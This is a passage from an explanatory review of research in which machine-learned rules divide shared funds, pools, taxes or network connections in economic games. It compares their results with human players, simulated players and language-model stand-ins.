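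A player's history could also produce the correlation. The learned rule may make large offers to people who have returned a lot, and such people are likely to return a lot again. Including the four previous rounds in the regression removes some of this effect, but the rule also depends on earlier rounds and on the size of the pool.

The simulated games described earlier are better evidence on this point. While all four virtual players were active, they returned a larger fraction of their offers under the learned rule than under the equal and mixed rules. The cap on returns can't explain that difference. Generosity might, but the learned rule also shut players out, and the virtual players may have imitated people who returned more to avoid being shut out.

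Fehr and Fischbacher's work on reciprocators makes coaxing plausible, since many people respond to generosity with generosity. A direct test would randomly vary the size of offers to players with similar records, with the pool at the same level, and compare the fractions they returned. Until someone runs this test, the lag analysis is better evidence of how the rule makes its offers than of how people react to them.

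### Three games in a row

Players in the first common-pool experiment had only one game to get used to a rule. Koster and colleagues therefore ran another, Experiment 4, in which 80 groups of four played three games in a row with the same partners. Half the groups played under the second version of the learned rule and half under the proportional rule. The pool started each game at 200 units. A game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. This time every round counted towards the players' pay.

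Players kept a larger total, called the surplus, under the learned rule in all three games, and the gap widened. The last column shows the test statistics converted to probabilities, as in the earlier comparison of the rules.

| Game | Test statistic (*z*) | Chance that a random group under the learned rule had a higher surplus than a random group under the proportional rule |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.22 | 64% |
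| Second | 4.99 | 82% |
| Third | 6.08 | 89% |

Between the first game and the third, the surplus grew under the learned rule (P = 0.005) and shrank under the proportional rule (P = 0.016), so the gap between them widened. Koster and colleagues conclude that the learned rule becomes more effective as people get to know it.

The two sets of players also received different instructions. Those under the proportional rule read how it worked and that the pool would last indefinitely if everyone kept 29 per cent of each offer. Those under the learned rule read only that the "manager" aimed to help all players earn as much as possible. The learned rule did better even though its players knew less about how to sustain the pool. But players under the proportional rule also read that anyone who kept more than 29 per cent might earn more than the others, which could have encouraged some of them to try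 it.

There are at least three ways to explain the improvement under the learned rule.

The first is selection by exclusion. A rule can raise the average return without changing anyone's behaviour if it sends more of the pool to people who already return a lot. Suppose two players always return 80 per cent of their offers and two always return 20 per cent. With equal offers, the group returns half of what it receives. If the rule makes offers only to the first two, the group returns 80 per cent. Selection probably helps the learned rule within a game, but it can't by itself explain why the third game went better than the first. The same four people started each game with a full pool and equal offers, and the researchers had stopped training the rule, so something about the players must have changed.

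Another possibility is that players learned how the rule responded to their returns, for example that keeping everything led to a few rounds without offers. Or they may have learned how the pool grows, which would help under any rule. Players under the proportional rule had already read about the 29 per cent, so they had less to learn about the pool. Part of the improvement under the learned rule could therefore have come from its players learning what the others had already been told, although they were already ahead in the first game.

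Players may also have come to trust the designer. A player who has been shut out and let back in has reason to expect the next exclusion to be short, and may be more willing to return most of an offer. The message about the manager's aims could have encouraged this trust from the start. Koster and colleagues gave players a questionnaire in Experiments 2 and 3 but describe none in Experiment 4, so they have no direct measure of how trust developed over the three games. Because the groups stayed together, players could also have come to trust each other more, which would have had much the same effect.

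The first round of each game partially tests whether people changed their behaviour, because everyone receives 50 units before the rule has excluded anyone. If people returned more in the first round of the third game than in the first round of the first game, the increase came from changed behaviour rather than selection. To separate learning from trust, researchers could put experienced players into new groups, or tell some players how the rule works and others only what it is for.

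Koster and colleagues don't explain the fall under the proportional rule. Some players may have learned to take their 50 units at the start and accept being shut out. Players may also have learned to compete to return more than each other, because anyone who returns a larger fraction than the others gains a growing share of the pool. If all four return 80 per cent of a full pool, they keep only 40 units a round between them instead of 57, because the extra growth disappears above the 200-unit limit. Either behaviour would lower the surplus, and only the individual choices can show which happened.

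### A suggestion without an incentive

A designer can also try to change behaviour without changing anyone's payoff. Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), in *From self-interest to collective action*, tested whether default choices affect how much people take from a shared resource. Their 412 participants played in groups of four for ten rounds, and each chose to take between 1 and 30 tokens per round. A player who took *x* tokens earned

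*x* × (2.3 − 0.025 × the total taken by the group).

The group earns most when each player takes 11 or 12 tokens. If everyone takes 11, each earns 13.2 units of the game's currency. But if one player takes 30 while the others take 11, she earns 21.75 and the others earn about 8 each. The equilibrium for selfish players is about 18 tokens each. If everyone takes 23, nobody earns anything. Unlike the pool in the 2025 study by Koster and colleagues, this resource recovers fully after every round.

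In the first five rounds, some groups saw a restrained default of 11 tokens already filled in, and others saw a greedy default of 23. Players could change the number. A control group had no default, and in the last five rounds nobody had one. Players took these amounts on average:

| | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained default (11) | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| No default | 15.9 | 16.7 |
| Greedy default (23) | 18.8 | 16.9 |

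The greedy default raised extraction for as long as it was on the screen. The restrained default lowered it for only two or three rounds, and the difference from the control group over the first five rounds was not statistically significant. Once the defaults were removed, the three groups took similar amounts.

The effect also depended on how much each participant cared about other people's earnings, which Montero-Porras and colleagues had measured before the game. The greedy default led cooperative people to take more, while the restrained default led selfish people to take less for about three rounds. The second finding is less certain because the control group had only 25 selfish participants.

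The incentives help explain why the restrained default faded so quickly. It suggested how much to take but didn't change the payoffs, so anyone who took more than her partners still earned more. The learned rule in Experiment 4 attached consequences to each choice, and its effect grew with experience. The two experiments used different games, so we can't compare them directly, but the contrast fits the idea that people test a suggestion and keep following it only when doing so pays.

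Koster and colleagues never removed the learned rule, so Experiment 4 doesn't show whether its players acquired a habit of cooperating. Evidence from punishment, which also changes payoffs, gives some reason to doubt that they did. Montero-Porras and colleagues note that contributions collapsed immediately when Fehr and Gächter removed the option to punish in their public goods experiments.

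## Does the designer need data from real people?

Virtual players require records from thousands of paid participants. Collecting these records would waste money if real people behaved enough like rational players, which require only computing time. Koster and colleagues tested this in their 2022 voting study. They trained another rule on rational players, kept the rest of the training the same as for HCRM, and had people vote between the two rules.

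### How the rational player decides

A rational player in this study has a single number *g*, which Koster and colleagues call its generosity. Two formulas govern its play:

*cᵢ,ₜ* = *eᵢ* / (1 + exp[−*gᵢ,ₜ*])

*gᵢ,ₜ₊₁* = *gᵢ,ₜ* + *αᵢ* × ∂(*yᵢ,ₜ* + *eᵢ* − *cᵢ,ₜ*)/∂*gᵢ,ₜ*.

The first formula turns a player's generosity into a contribution *c* between zero and the whole endowment *e*. A player with a generosity of 0 gives half the endowment. The program draws each player's starting generosity from a bell curve around 0, so about two thirds of players begin by giving between 27 and 73 per cent of their endowment.

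The second formula changes generosity after every round. The expression in brackets is the player's income, which is the payout *y* plus the coins it kept. The symbol ∂ stands for a rate of change, here how much income would have risen if the player had been slightly more generous and the others had acted the same. If giving a little more would have raised its income, the player gives more in the next round. The learning rate *αᵢ*, which differs between players and averages 3, sets the size of the change.

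Suppose *α* is 3, the player starts by giving 5 of its 10 coins, and the program counts the 10 coins as one unit. Under an equal split, the player loses 0.6 coins for each coin it gives, and its contribution falls to 3.9 coins in round 2 and about 0.7 by round 10. Under the libertarian rule, it gains 0.6 coins for each coin it gives, and its contribution rises to about 9.3. Human head players' contributions moved in the same directions under these rules, but much less uniformly.

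The player is "rational" only in a narrow sense. It knows exactly how the rule would pay it, which people had to discover, but it looks only at the current round and considers only slightly larger or smaller contributions. It doesn't return favours or retaliate. The method also used some human data, because the rational players voted by a formula that Koster and colleagues had derived from people's votes in the pilot experiments.

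### The vote between the two rules

Of the 736 people who played ten rounds under each rule, 421 (57.2 per cent) voted for HCRM. In groups with unequal endowments, the rule trained on rational players favoured the tail players so heavily that the head player soon stopped contributing. The fund shrank so much that Koster and colleagues describe the result as bad for everyone, including the tail players.

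Groups earned more surplus under HCRM on average. The published test statistic (*t* = 7.96 across 184 groups) implies that the average difference was about 0.6 times the standard deviation of the differences across groups. If those differences followed a bell curve, about 72 per cent of groups earned more under HCRM.

Koster and colleagues don't explain why the simulated games failed to expose the problem. One possible reason is that a rational player never compares its contribution with giving nothing. Suppose a head player gets 4 coins back for giving 9, and 6 coins back for giving 10. The tenth coin earns 2, so a rational player keeps giving all 10 coins and ends each round with 6. A person can see that she would have 10 if she gave nothing. Unlike a rational player, she may also resent that most of the fund goes to the others.

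In groups with equal endowments, the two rules did about equally well, with 71 of 148 votes for HCRM. In the unequal groups, HCRM took 350 of 588 votes, or 59.5 per cent. Koster and colleagues suggest that rational models may describe people well when everybody starts with the same amount, but the votes support a weaker conclusion. Only 37 groups had equal endowments, so the votes could have missed a moderate preference for either rule. Equal endowments also leave no richer head player for a majority to exploit, so any simulated player that contributes more when that raises its earnings will push training towards a rule that rewards contributions, even if the player resembles people poorly in other ways.

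The test involved only one rule of each kind and one model of self-interest. A simulated player that planned ahead or valued fairness might have led to a better rule, and an economist could write such a player without recording thousands of games. The result shows that these particular rational players were a poor guide when some people started richer than others, which is also when a designer's choices are hardest.

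### Fast players and a slow designer

Training a rule on players who learn creates another difficulty. If the designer adjusts the rule while the players adjust to it, each responds to what the other did earlier. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that the rule then fits the players' past behaviour and that training can become unstable.

Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, avoid this by nesting one learning process inside another. The program draws new players with random starting strategies and holds the rule fixed while they learn. After each play, every player shifts its strategy a little towards a higher payoff:

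*θₚ* ← *θₚ* + *γₚ* × (gradient of the player's payoff).

In the sharing game, a player's strategy *θₚ* is just the fraction of its endowment that it contributes, and *γₚ* is the size of the step. The program adds up the designer's score over all the plays and only then adjusts the rule, once:

*θₘ* ← *θₘ* + *γₘ* × (gradient of the summed score).

Here *θₘ* stands for the adjustable values in the rule network. The program then discards the players and draws new ones. In the sharing game, the players learned over 10 plays, and the designer made 5,000 adjustments. The rule did not change while the players learned. Each new set of players started as beginners and learned in the same way as the previous set, so what the designer had learned about players' reactions stayed true.

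The designer's score in this study was the players' average income. Every rule pays out the whole fund, so the same contributions produce the same total income under any rule. If four players with 10 coins each give 5, they end with 52 coins between them, however the fund is divided. A designer that looked at only one play would therefore have no reason to prefer any rule. It has to take learning into account, because the rules differ only in what players learn to do next. Under an equal split, the total falls towards 40, and when each player gets back 1.6 times what she gave, it rises towards 64.

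Balaguer and colleagues report that, with simulated players, the trained rule beat an equal split, a random split, and payment in proportion to either the coins or the fraction of endowment each player gave. Payment in proportion to coins already makes it best for every player to give everything, so a trained rule can raise the total further only by getting players to that point sooner. Summing the score over all ten plays rewards this. HCRM may have gained in a similar way. Tacchetti and colleagues note that in groups with equal endowments it overcompensated generous players, presumably so that people would learn faster that giving pays.

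The program can compute the gradient of the summed score by tracing how a small change in the rule would alter every step of the players' learning. This requires the players' learning formula, which nobody has for real people. Balaguer and colleagues also tried a method that needs only the outcomes. The program makes 256 slightly altered copies of the designer, lets new players learn against each copy, and shifts the original towards the copies that scored well. They tested this method in 12 simple two-player games where the designer was one of the players. It matched the best of the standard strategies in 11 and beat them all in the prisoner's dilemma.

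Balaguer and colleagues then tested the sharing rule, which they had trained without any human data, on 236 groups of people with endowments in the ratio 10:5:4:3. Each group played ten rounds in place of the ten simulated plays. The team reports that the trained rule again outperformed the alternatives, but they show this in a graph and give no significance test. So many people dropped out that a program replaced 39 per cent of the responses with random choices. The team left those choices out of the analysis, but the remaining players had been reacting to them. This is encouraging but rough evidence that such a rule can work with people.

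This result is compatible with the vote that the other rational rule lost, because the two designers had different goals and their rules faced different competition. A designer that maximises total income gains nothing by moving coins from the head player to the tail players. A designer that maximises votes does gain, but it has to estimate how many coins it can move before the head player stops giving, and imitations of people are most useful for that estimate. *The Good Shepherd* compared its rule with hand-written and random ones, and nobody tested that rule against one trained on imitations.

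### Good imitations need good rules

Imitation has its own circular problem, which Tacchetti and colleagues call a general paradox of the method. The designer needs simulated players who respond as people would in order to find a good rule, but training those players requires records of people playing under a rule that doesn't exist yet. The available records come from worse rules, under which people may have learned to give little.

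Balaguer and colleagues built HCMD-zero, the method behind the other rule with a threshold, to address this problem gradually. It starts with a rule network with random values. In each cycle, people vote between two games under the current rule, networks learn to predict contributions and votes from all the records so far, and the rule trains in simulated elections against itself. The program then compares all the versions so far in simulated elections and stops when the newest one no longer gains a meaningful advantage.

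Too many adjustments in one cycle move the rule too far from the recorded games, but making too few means the team has to recruit people for more cycles. Balaguer and colleagues settled on 2,000 adjustments in every cycle except the last, which had 10,000.

The process stopped after seven cycles, each with 42 to 101 groups. It cost about $40,000 and used 1,242 games, roughly a quarter of the 4,809 used for HCRM. The final rule was tested against only one baseline, liberal egalitarian, and its lead in popularity narrowly missed statistical significance. Tacchetti and colleagues therefore overstated the result when they later wrote that the rule was more popular than strong baselines designed by humans.

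The cycles also give some idea of how quickly an imitation goes out of date. Balaguer and colleagues measured how well the networks from each cycle predicted the contributions in other cycles. On the fourth cycle's games, the excess error was 23.3 per cent for the second cycle's network and 13.8 per cent for the third's. They take this as a sign that people changed their behaviour as the rule changed, which is probably at least partly right. But the third network had also learned from more groups than the second, 169 compared with 118. Both were compared with the fourth cycle's own network, which was larger and had learned from those same games.

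Learning from real people requires some of them to live under unfinished rules. This hardly matters in a game for small stakes, but Balaguer and colleagues say the method is viable only where it is safe to explore, and they suggest starting with simulated data to rule out harmful policies. Tacchetti and colleagues similarly propose starting with the rule that would be best for rational players and refining it with people. The starting rule would then be a reasonable first draft, and human data would correct it where people behave differently from self-interested players.

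### Predicting a rule nobody had played

The 2025 common-pool study offers the most direct check on virtual players. Koster and colleagues compared simulated and human games on total surplus, the Gini coefficient, the average number of active players and the round in which the pool ran out. They conclude that the virtual players behaved "almost exactly like real human players".

They then used the virtual players to forecast how well a new rule would perform. This was the interpolating rule, a simple formula they wrote after studying the learned rule, and it was absent from the training data. The simulations predicted that it would do very well and would probably be indistinguishable from the learned rule. The forecast was right in a later experiment with 40 groups per rule, even though the people had read an explanation of the interpolating rule that the virtual players could not take into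 account. Both rules produced a reliably higher surplus than the proportional rule and did not differ reliably from each other.

This is a success, but the new rule was close to those in the virtual players' training games. The interpolating rule mixes equal and proportional offers and changes the mixture as the pool fills. The training games had covered many such mixtures, each fixed for a whole game. Koster and colleagues say that their model could in theory evaluate any new rule, but the study doesn't test this for a rule built from unfamiliar parts, such as one that lets players bid for their share.

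The comparison also concerns whole groups, so errors about individual players could cancel out in a group's total. That may not matter when choosing between rules by their surplus, but it would matter for a rule that singles out particular players, as the learned rule does when it excludes them. Koster and colleagues show human results overlapping with a spread of simulated ones, but give no single figure for the size of the error. Accuracy about contributions also doesn't guarantee accuracy about preferences, since the virtual voters in the 2022 study left most of the variation in how people voted unexplained.

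### When a group jumps

A model trained to imitate people learns how they behaved in the recorded situations. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that such a model can't account for a group's jump from one equilibrium to another, such as the sudden spread of the telephone once enough people had one.

Suppose 10 people in a town of 100 own a telephone, and each of the others will buy one as soon as 30 people have one. The monthly records show no purchases, so a neural network trained on them will predict that nobody will ever buy. But if the town gives telephones to 20 more people, the remaining 70 will buy their own. The network can therefore be right about every month on record and still be wrong about the effect of the giveaway.

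Social dilemmas can have such tipping points, because many people contribute only if they expect others to. Records of groups that never passed the tipping point contain little information about what happens beyond it. This seriously limits a designer trying to move a group from an equilibrium where nobody cooperates to one where everybody does.

A model of incentives can represent the jump because it includes the reason people buy. But someone has to work out those incentives from behaviour, and the same records are no more helpful for that. If the town has never had more than 10 telephones, nobody can tell whether people are waiting for 30 others to buy one or for 60. Tacchetti and colleagues make this point too. HCMD-zero reduces the problem by collecting new records after each change in the rule, but it may never reach the tipping point if every small step towards it looks useless.

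### Language models as participants

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, have learned from descriptions of far more situations than any laboratory has recorded. If they responded to a new rule as people do, a designer could test the rule without recruiting anyone. Several researchers have had language models play the standard games to check whether they respond as people do.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) repeats, with language models, the experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which players chose between a version of the public goods game with sanctions and one without. The best models came close to people's results. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.71 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for people. The best models, like people, almost all moved to the version with sanctions.

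However, the models sustained cooperation differently from people. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, with between 0 and 0.88 punishments per reward, while people punished 1.66 times per reward. A designer who looked only at contributions would think the models were excellent substitutes for people. If the designer then made punishment more expensive, people might well cooperate less, while models that hardly punished would have little reason to change. The models that did best were also conventional ones, whereas models trained to reason before answering became free riders, as the study's full title says.

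One game in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) had four players, ten rounds and a return of 0.4 per unit contributed, the same as the 2022 game under an equal split. First-round contributions were close enough to people's in 8 of the 11 models with usable results, but none matched by the last round. The later rounds matter more for designing a rule, because people choose their first contribution before the rule has paid anybody, and the designer needs to know what they do afterwards.

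Bin Tareaf also checked whether the models responded to the payoffs or repeated results from their training data. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. In an altered version, a player who rejected an offer received 40 points, so rejecting any lower offer earned more than accepting it. Only one of the 12 models, the one trained to reason, set its threshold for accepting offers where the new payoffs required. Two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never developed a threshold. Irrelevant details also had large effects. When Bin Tareaf listed the two possible actions in the opposite order, one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points.

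These models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so larger ones may do better. But a designer relies on the ability that most of them lacked, because a new rule changes the payoffs. People don't follow payoffs perfectly either, so a good substitute would have to deviate in the same way.

A more promising approach is to give language models records of how particular people played. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) builds 3,691 behavioral profiles from 366 public goods games and uses them to simulate games outside those records. Each of the 366 games had a different design, varying in features such as group size, length, the return on contributions, and whether players could talk, reward or punish. The study evaluates the simulations by how close each group's earnings came to what it would have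 earned if everyone had contributed everything.

Such varied records should help with the circular problem, since they show how people behave under many rules, not just a few poor ones. But for each simulated game, the program draws profiles only from games where players had the same ability to talk, reward and punish. If a rule gave players something entirely new to do, people would still have to try it first.

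## What other kinds of rule have machines learned?

The learned rules described so far all divide either a fund that players have paid into or a pool that they draw on. A designer can also control extra rewards and fines, tax rates, who interacts with whom, or many small pools that overlap. Researchers have used groups of people to test machine-made changes to who interacts with whom, and one early tax schedule had a small role in a human trial. The other studies used only simulated players.

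### Rewards and fines

Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, trained a designer that watches two players and raises or lowers each one's payoff by up to 3 points a round. Each player is a learning program with one adjustable number, which sets its probability of cooperating. The program shifts that number in whichever direction raises its own payoff. Both players start by cooperating a quarter of the time.

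The designer's score is the players' total payoff, not counting its own payments. As in *The Good Shepherd*, the rule can therefore affect the score only through what the players learn to do next, so Baumann has the designer look one learning step ahead. The training program estimates how a change in payments would alter the score by calculating

the sum over players of (effect of the payments on the player's next learning step) × (effect of that step on the total payoff).

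In Baumann's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other's by 3, so the total rises by 2. A reward of more than 1 point for cooperating, or a fine of more than 1 point for defecting, is enough to reverse the direction in which a player learns.

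Baumann also made rewards and fines slightly costly to the designer. The designer began by rewarding cooperation, then switched to fining defection once cooperation was common. If players cooperate in 25 per cent of rounds, a reward of 1 point costs 0.25 points a round on average and an equally effective fine costs 0.75. If they cooperate in 99 per cent of rounds, the reward costs 0.99 and the fine only 0.01. The total paid out each round therefore shrank towards zero, while the threat of a fine remained.

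Baumann then switched the designer off to see whether cooperation would last. He tested this in the prisoner's dilemma and two related games, Chicken and Stag Hunt, where a player's best choice depends on what the other does. The percentages below are averages over ten runs, measured after 4,000 rounds with the designer and again after another 4,000 without it.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
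|---|---|---|---|
| Lone defector gets | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Lone cooperator gets | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Both cooperate, no designer | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Both cooperate, with designer | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Both cooperate, after designer stops | 0.5% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

Cooperation lasted only in Stag Hunt, and the payoffs explain why. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 3*p* points on average and defecting earns 1 + *p*, so cooperating is better whenever *p* is above one half. Players who start with a one-quarter probability of cooperating learn to defect, but once the designer has raised that probability above one half, they keep cooperating out of self-interest, much as giving away some telephones in the town leads everyone else to buy one. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always better by 1 point, so cooperation disappeared without the designer.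 In Chicken, a player does better by defecting when the other almost always cooperates. Results there varied widely between runs, and cooperation may still have been falling when the runs ended.

For selfish players, the public goods game is like the prisoner's dilemma, so the benefit of a temporary rule would not last. In a group with many reciprocators, the game could be more like Stag Hunt and the benefit might last, although contributions collapsed when Fehr and Gächter removed punishment.

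A designer that can only move points from one player to the other is more like the rules for sharing a fund. Under this restriction, mutual cooperation was still 98.9 per cent in Chicken and 91.4 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, but it averaged 69.2 per cent in Stag Hunt, with a standard deviation of 45.3 points. These figures are consistent with nearly full cooperation in seven runs and almost none in three. Transfers work less well in Stag Hunt because they can't make mutual cooperation more attractive to both players at once.

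The results also depend on how much information the designer has. In the runs in the table, it had exact information about how the players' behaviour affected their payoffs. When it had to estimate this from their play, as it would with people, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 98.7 to 61.3 per cent, and average payments rose from 0.77 to 3.31 points a round.

The method also had trouble in a more complex game, where Baumann calls the results mixed. Two players moved around a 3-by-3 grid and collected coins worth 1 point each, but when a player took a coin of the other's colour, the other lost 2 points. If both players take every coin, they average zero points. Over five training runs of 250,000 games each, the designer generally raised scores above zero, but by very different amounts, and in one run a player ended up well below zero.

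A program can also influence a group by joining the game, without paying anyone. Kulkarni and Brunswicker (2024), in *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation*, put a trained player into a public goods game with three simulated players who respond to how satisfied they are with their payoffs. It could influence them only through its own contributions. Total contributions were 8 to 9 per cent higher than in groups without it. If that total includes the program's own contributions, part of the gain may come from replacing one player with a more generous one.

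### Taxes

Researchers at Harvard and the software company Salesforce trained a neural network to set income taxes in a simulated economy. They introduced the project in a preprint, *The AI Economist* (2020). Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) published results from a later version in a paper also titled *The AI Economist*.

In this economy, four or ten workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them for coins, and build houses. A house earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. Workers like coins and dislike effort. They soon specialised, with skilled workers buying materials to build houses and the others gathering materials to sell. Each game has ten tax years. At the start of each year, the designer sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end it divides the revenue equally among the workers. The designer can see workers' incomes and trades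 but not their skills.

The designer's main score was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins earned, and equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, rescaled so that it reaches 0 when one worker has everything. Suppose four workers end with 400, 200, 100 and 100 coins. Equality is about 0.58 and the total is 800, so the score is 467. If a tax leaves them with 250, 200, 150 and 150 coins instead, the total falls to 750, but equality rises to 0.84 and the score to 633. A tax can therefore raise the score despite a large loss of output if it makes incomes sufficiently more equal.

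The workers and the designer learned simultaneously by reinforcement learning, without the nesting used in *The Good Shepherd*. This can make training unstable. In particular, a worker taxed heavily before it has learned to earn much may learn to do nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore phased in the penalty for effort first and taxes afterwards. They then exposed the workers to nearly random tax rates, and let the designer start improving its rates only after about 30 million steps. The designer failed to improve when it started too early.

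They first tested the method in a simpler economy, in which 100 workers each decide once how much to work. A formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez already gives the best taxes for this economy, and the trained designer arrived at much the same rates.

In the economy with trading and building, the trained designer scored 12 per cent higher than Saez's formula with four workers and 8.6 per cent higher with ten. The formula needs an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to taxes, and Zheng and colleagues used whichever value gave it the best results. The formula's weakness is that it assumes one worker's response to a tax doesn't affect the others. In the simulation, a higher tax on the most skilled builder led it to buy less wood and stone. This lowered prices and reduced the incomes of the poorest workers, who earned far too little to pay the higher rate themselves.

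With four workers, the learned rates were highest on income between 39 and 160 coins, and lowest in the brackets on either side. *The AI Economist* equates a coin with $1,000, so the highest rates applied to what would be middle and upper-middle incomes. During training the designer also raised the rate on the first 9 or so coins. Low earners get back at least as much of this tax as they pay, because the revenue is divided equally among the workers. If the rate on the first 9.7 coins is 50 per cent and all four workers earn more than that, each pays 4.85 coins and gets 4.85 back. Someone who earns less gets back more than she pays, but she also has less reason to earn more.

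The workers learned to reduce their taxes by earning unevenly over time. In an invented example, if the tax is 10 per cent on the first 40 coins, 50 per cent between 40 and 160, and 10 per cent above that, a worker who earns 150 coins in each of two years pays 118. If she earns 300 in one year and nothing in the next, she pays 78. Under rates that only rise with income, uneven earnings are usually taxed more, and Zheng and colleagues saw no such gaming under their version of the US federal schedule. Gaming reduced the trained designer's revenue, but the designer still collected more than the alternatives did.

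These gains come from a simulated economy of at most ten rational workers, and Zheng and colleagues say that their conclusions are not meant for the real world. Tacchetti and colleagues point out in their review that results from such a simulation are only as good as the model behind it. In the 2020 preprint, the team also tested a learned schedule on US workers from the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk, without retraining it for them. The schedule did about as well as Saez's formula. This is some evidence that it can work with people, but not that it keeps the advantage it had in the simulation.

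### Who meets whom

In many games on networks, people interact only with those they are connected to, so a designer can influence them without changing their payoffs. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a designer in simulation to recommend which connections to make and which to break, then tested it on groups of 16 people playing a cooperation game for money.

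By the end of the game, 77.7 per cent of choices were cooperative in the 13 groups with the trained designer, compared with 42.8 per cent in the 11 groups whose connections never changed. Some of this 35-point gap may come from changing connections at all, rather than from choosing them well. People in the same group influence each other, so the 24 groups are a better measure of the sample size than the 384 people in them.

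Earlier strategies separated defectors from cooperators, and McKee and colleagues also tested this approach in another 24 groups. The trained designer was more conciliatory, moving defectors into small neighbourhoods of people who mostly cooperated, to encourage the defectors to cooperate.

This approach could work on reciprocators. A reciprocator who has defected has a reason to change if her few neighbours all cooperate, but not if she is surrounded by other defectors. Keeping the neighbourhood small also limits the harm if she goes on defecting, since she can take advantage of only two or three people instead of ten. The learned rule for the common pool was similarly forgiving. However, a committed free rider would also welcome cooperative neighbours, so the approach depends on how many defectors are willing to change.

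Simple hand-programmed bots can also raise cooperation in this way, without deep learning. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), 1,024 people played a public goods game in 64 networks, some of which included bots that used only local information. When the bots intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4 per cent at the start to 79.4 per cent at the end.

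The final cooperation rates in the two studies are close, but they don't show that the hand-written and learned approaches work equally well. The games were different, and Shirado and Christakis's groups started at 60.4 per cent, well above where McKee and colleagues' static groups finished. Only a trial of both approaches in the same game could show how much the training adds.

A designer of this kind also affects people in ways that payoffs don't measure. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that opaque algorithms that shape social connections could have side effects, such as the polarised opinions seen on social media. Training a designer only to raise cooperation would not penalise it for these effects.

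### Many small pools

The common-pool game described earlier has one pool and four players. Oin and colleagues simulated 50 players on a network, where each player has a pool that she shares with her neighbours. The average player has four neighbours, so she belongs to five pools. The designer decides how to divide each pool among its members.

Every player starts with 20 units and either cooperates or defects. A cooperator with four neighbours contributes 5 units plus half of what she has above 5, so she starts by contributing 12.5 units, 2.5 to each pool. Each pool grows by 50 per cent, up to a limit that rises with the number of members who cooperate. Every player also loses a few units to upkeep each round. A player with four neighbours falls into the poverty trap if she has fewer than 5 units.

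The players don't work out what would be best for them. Each one looks at a randomly chosen neighbour and copies that neighbour's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[her own payoff − the neighbour's payoff]).

A player copies its neighbour with a probability of 50 per cent if both earned the same, 88 per cent if the neighbour earned 2 units more, and 12 per cent if the neighbour earned 2 units less. A rule therefore spreads cooperation if cooperators tend to earn more than the defectors next to them. People also imitate success, but they can respond to fairness, threats and expectations too, which don't affect these players.

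Oin and colleagues trained the designer to maximise the players' average resources, without directly rewarding cooperation or equality. It could not learn this without help, and cooperation averaged 5 per cent over eight attempts. They then had the designer imitate hand-written rules early in training, and gradually removed this guidance. With equal and proportional sharing as examples, cooperation reached 61 per cent. After they added a third example, a version of the interpolating rule from the 2025 study by Koster and colleagues, cooperation exceeded 90 per cent in seven of eight attempts. The designer's success therefore depended heavily on a formula that people had written after studying an earlier learned rule.

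To find out what the designer had learned, Oin and colleagues fitted a mixture of three simple rules to its decisions: equal shares, shares in proportion to contributions, and giving the pool to the player at its centre. On networks where everyone has four neighbours, the mixture depended on the average wealth of the pool's members:

| Average wealth of members | Proportional | Equal | To the player at the centre |
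|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17 units | 55% | 40% | 4% |
| 17 to 24 | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| 24 to 53 | 99% | 1% | Under 1% |
| 53 to 383 | 96–98% | 2–3% | Up to 2% |
| Above 383 | 87–97% | 3–12% | Up to 2% |

Oin and colleagues describe the rule in the table as related to the interpolating rule, but the two behave in opposite ways at low levels of wealth. The interpolating rule shares most equally when the pool is full, whereas the rule in the table is nearly proportional most of the time and shares most equally when people are poor. One likely reason is that poor players in this simulation can't cooperate at all, so giving them more lets them contribute later. The two rules also respond to different quantities, the interpolating rule to the size of the pool and the other to its members' wealth. This research therefore doesn't support sharing more equally when resources are plentiful as a general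 lesson.

The evidence for equal sharing among the poor comes from the group where the mixture fits worst. In this poorest group, its shares differed from the designer's by 0.07 on average, when the average share in a pool of five is 0.20. In most of the other groups, the error was below 0.01.

When some players had many more neighbours than others, the designer's decisions also depended on how many neighbours the player at the centre of each pool had, and Oin and colleagues wrote a second formula that includes this number. The designer sometimes favoured the central player if that player had few neighbours, and mostly divided the pool proportionally if the player had a middling number. In pools around the best-connected players, it divided the pool more equally when the members were rich.

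This formula was more reliable than the trained designer it imitates. Oin and colleagues tested both on newly generated networks for 20,000 rounds, whereas the designer had trained on games of 200 rounds. On two of the four kinds of network, cooperation under the designer rose and then declined, while inequality increased. The formula kept cooperation high on all four kinds, and kept the Gini coefficient about as low as it would be if everyone cooperated and every pool shared equally. For instance, the coefficient was 0.28 on networks with a few very well-connected players, where some inequality is unavoidable because those players belong to more pools.

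### Rules written by language models

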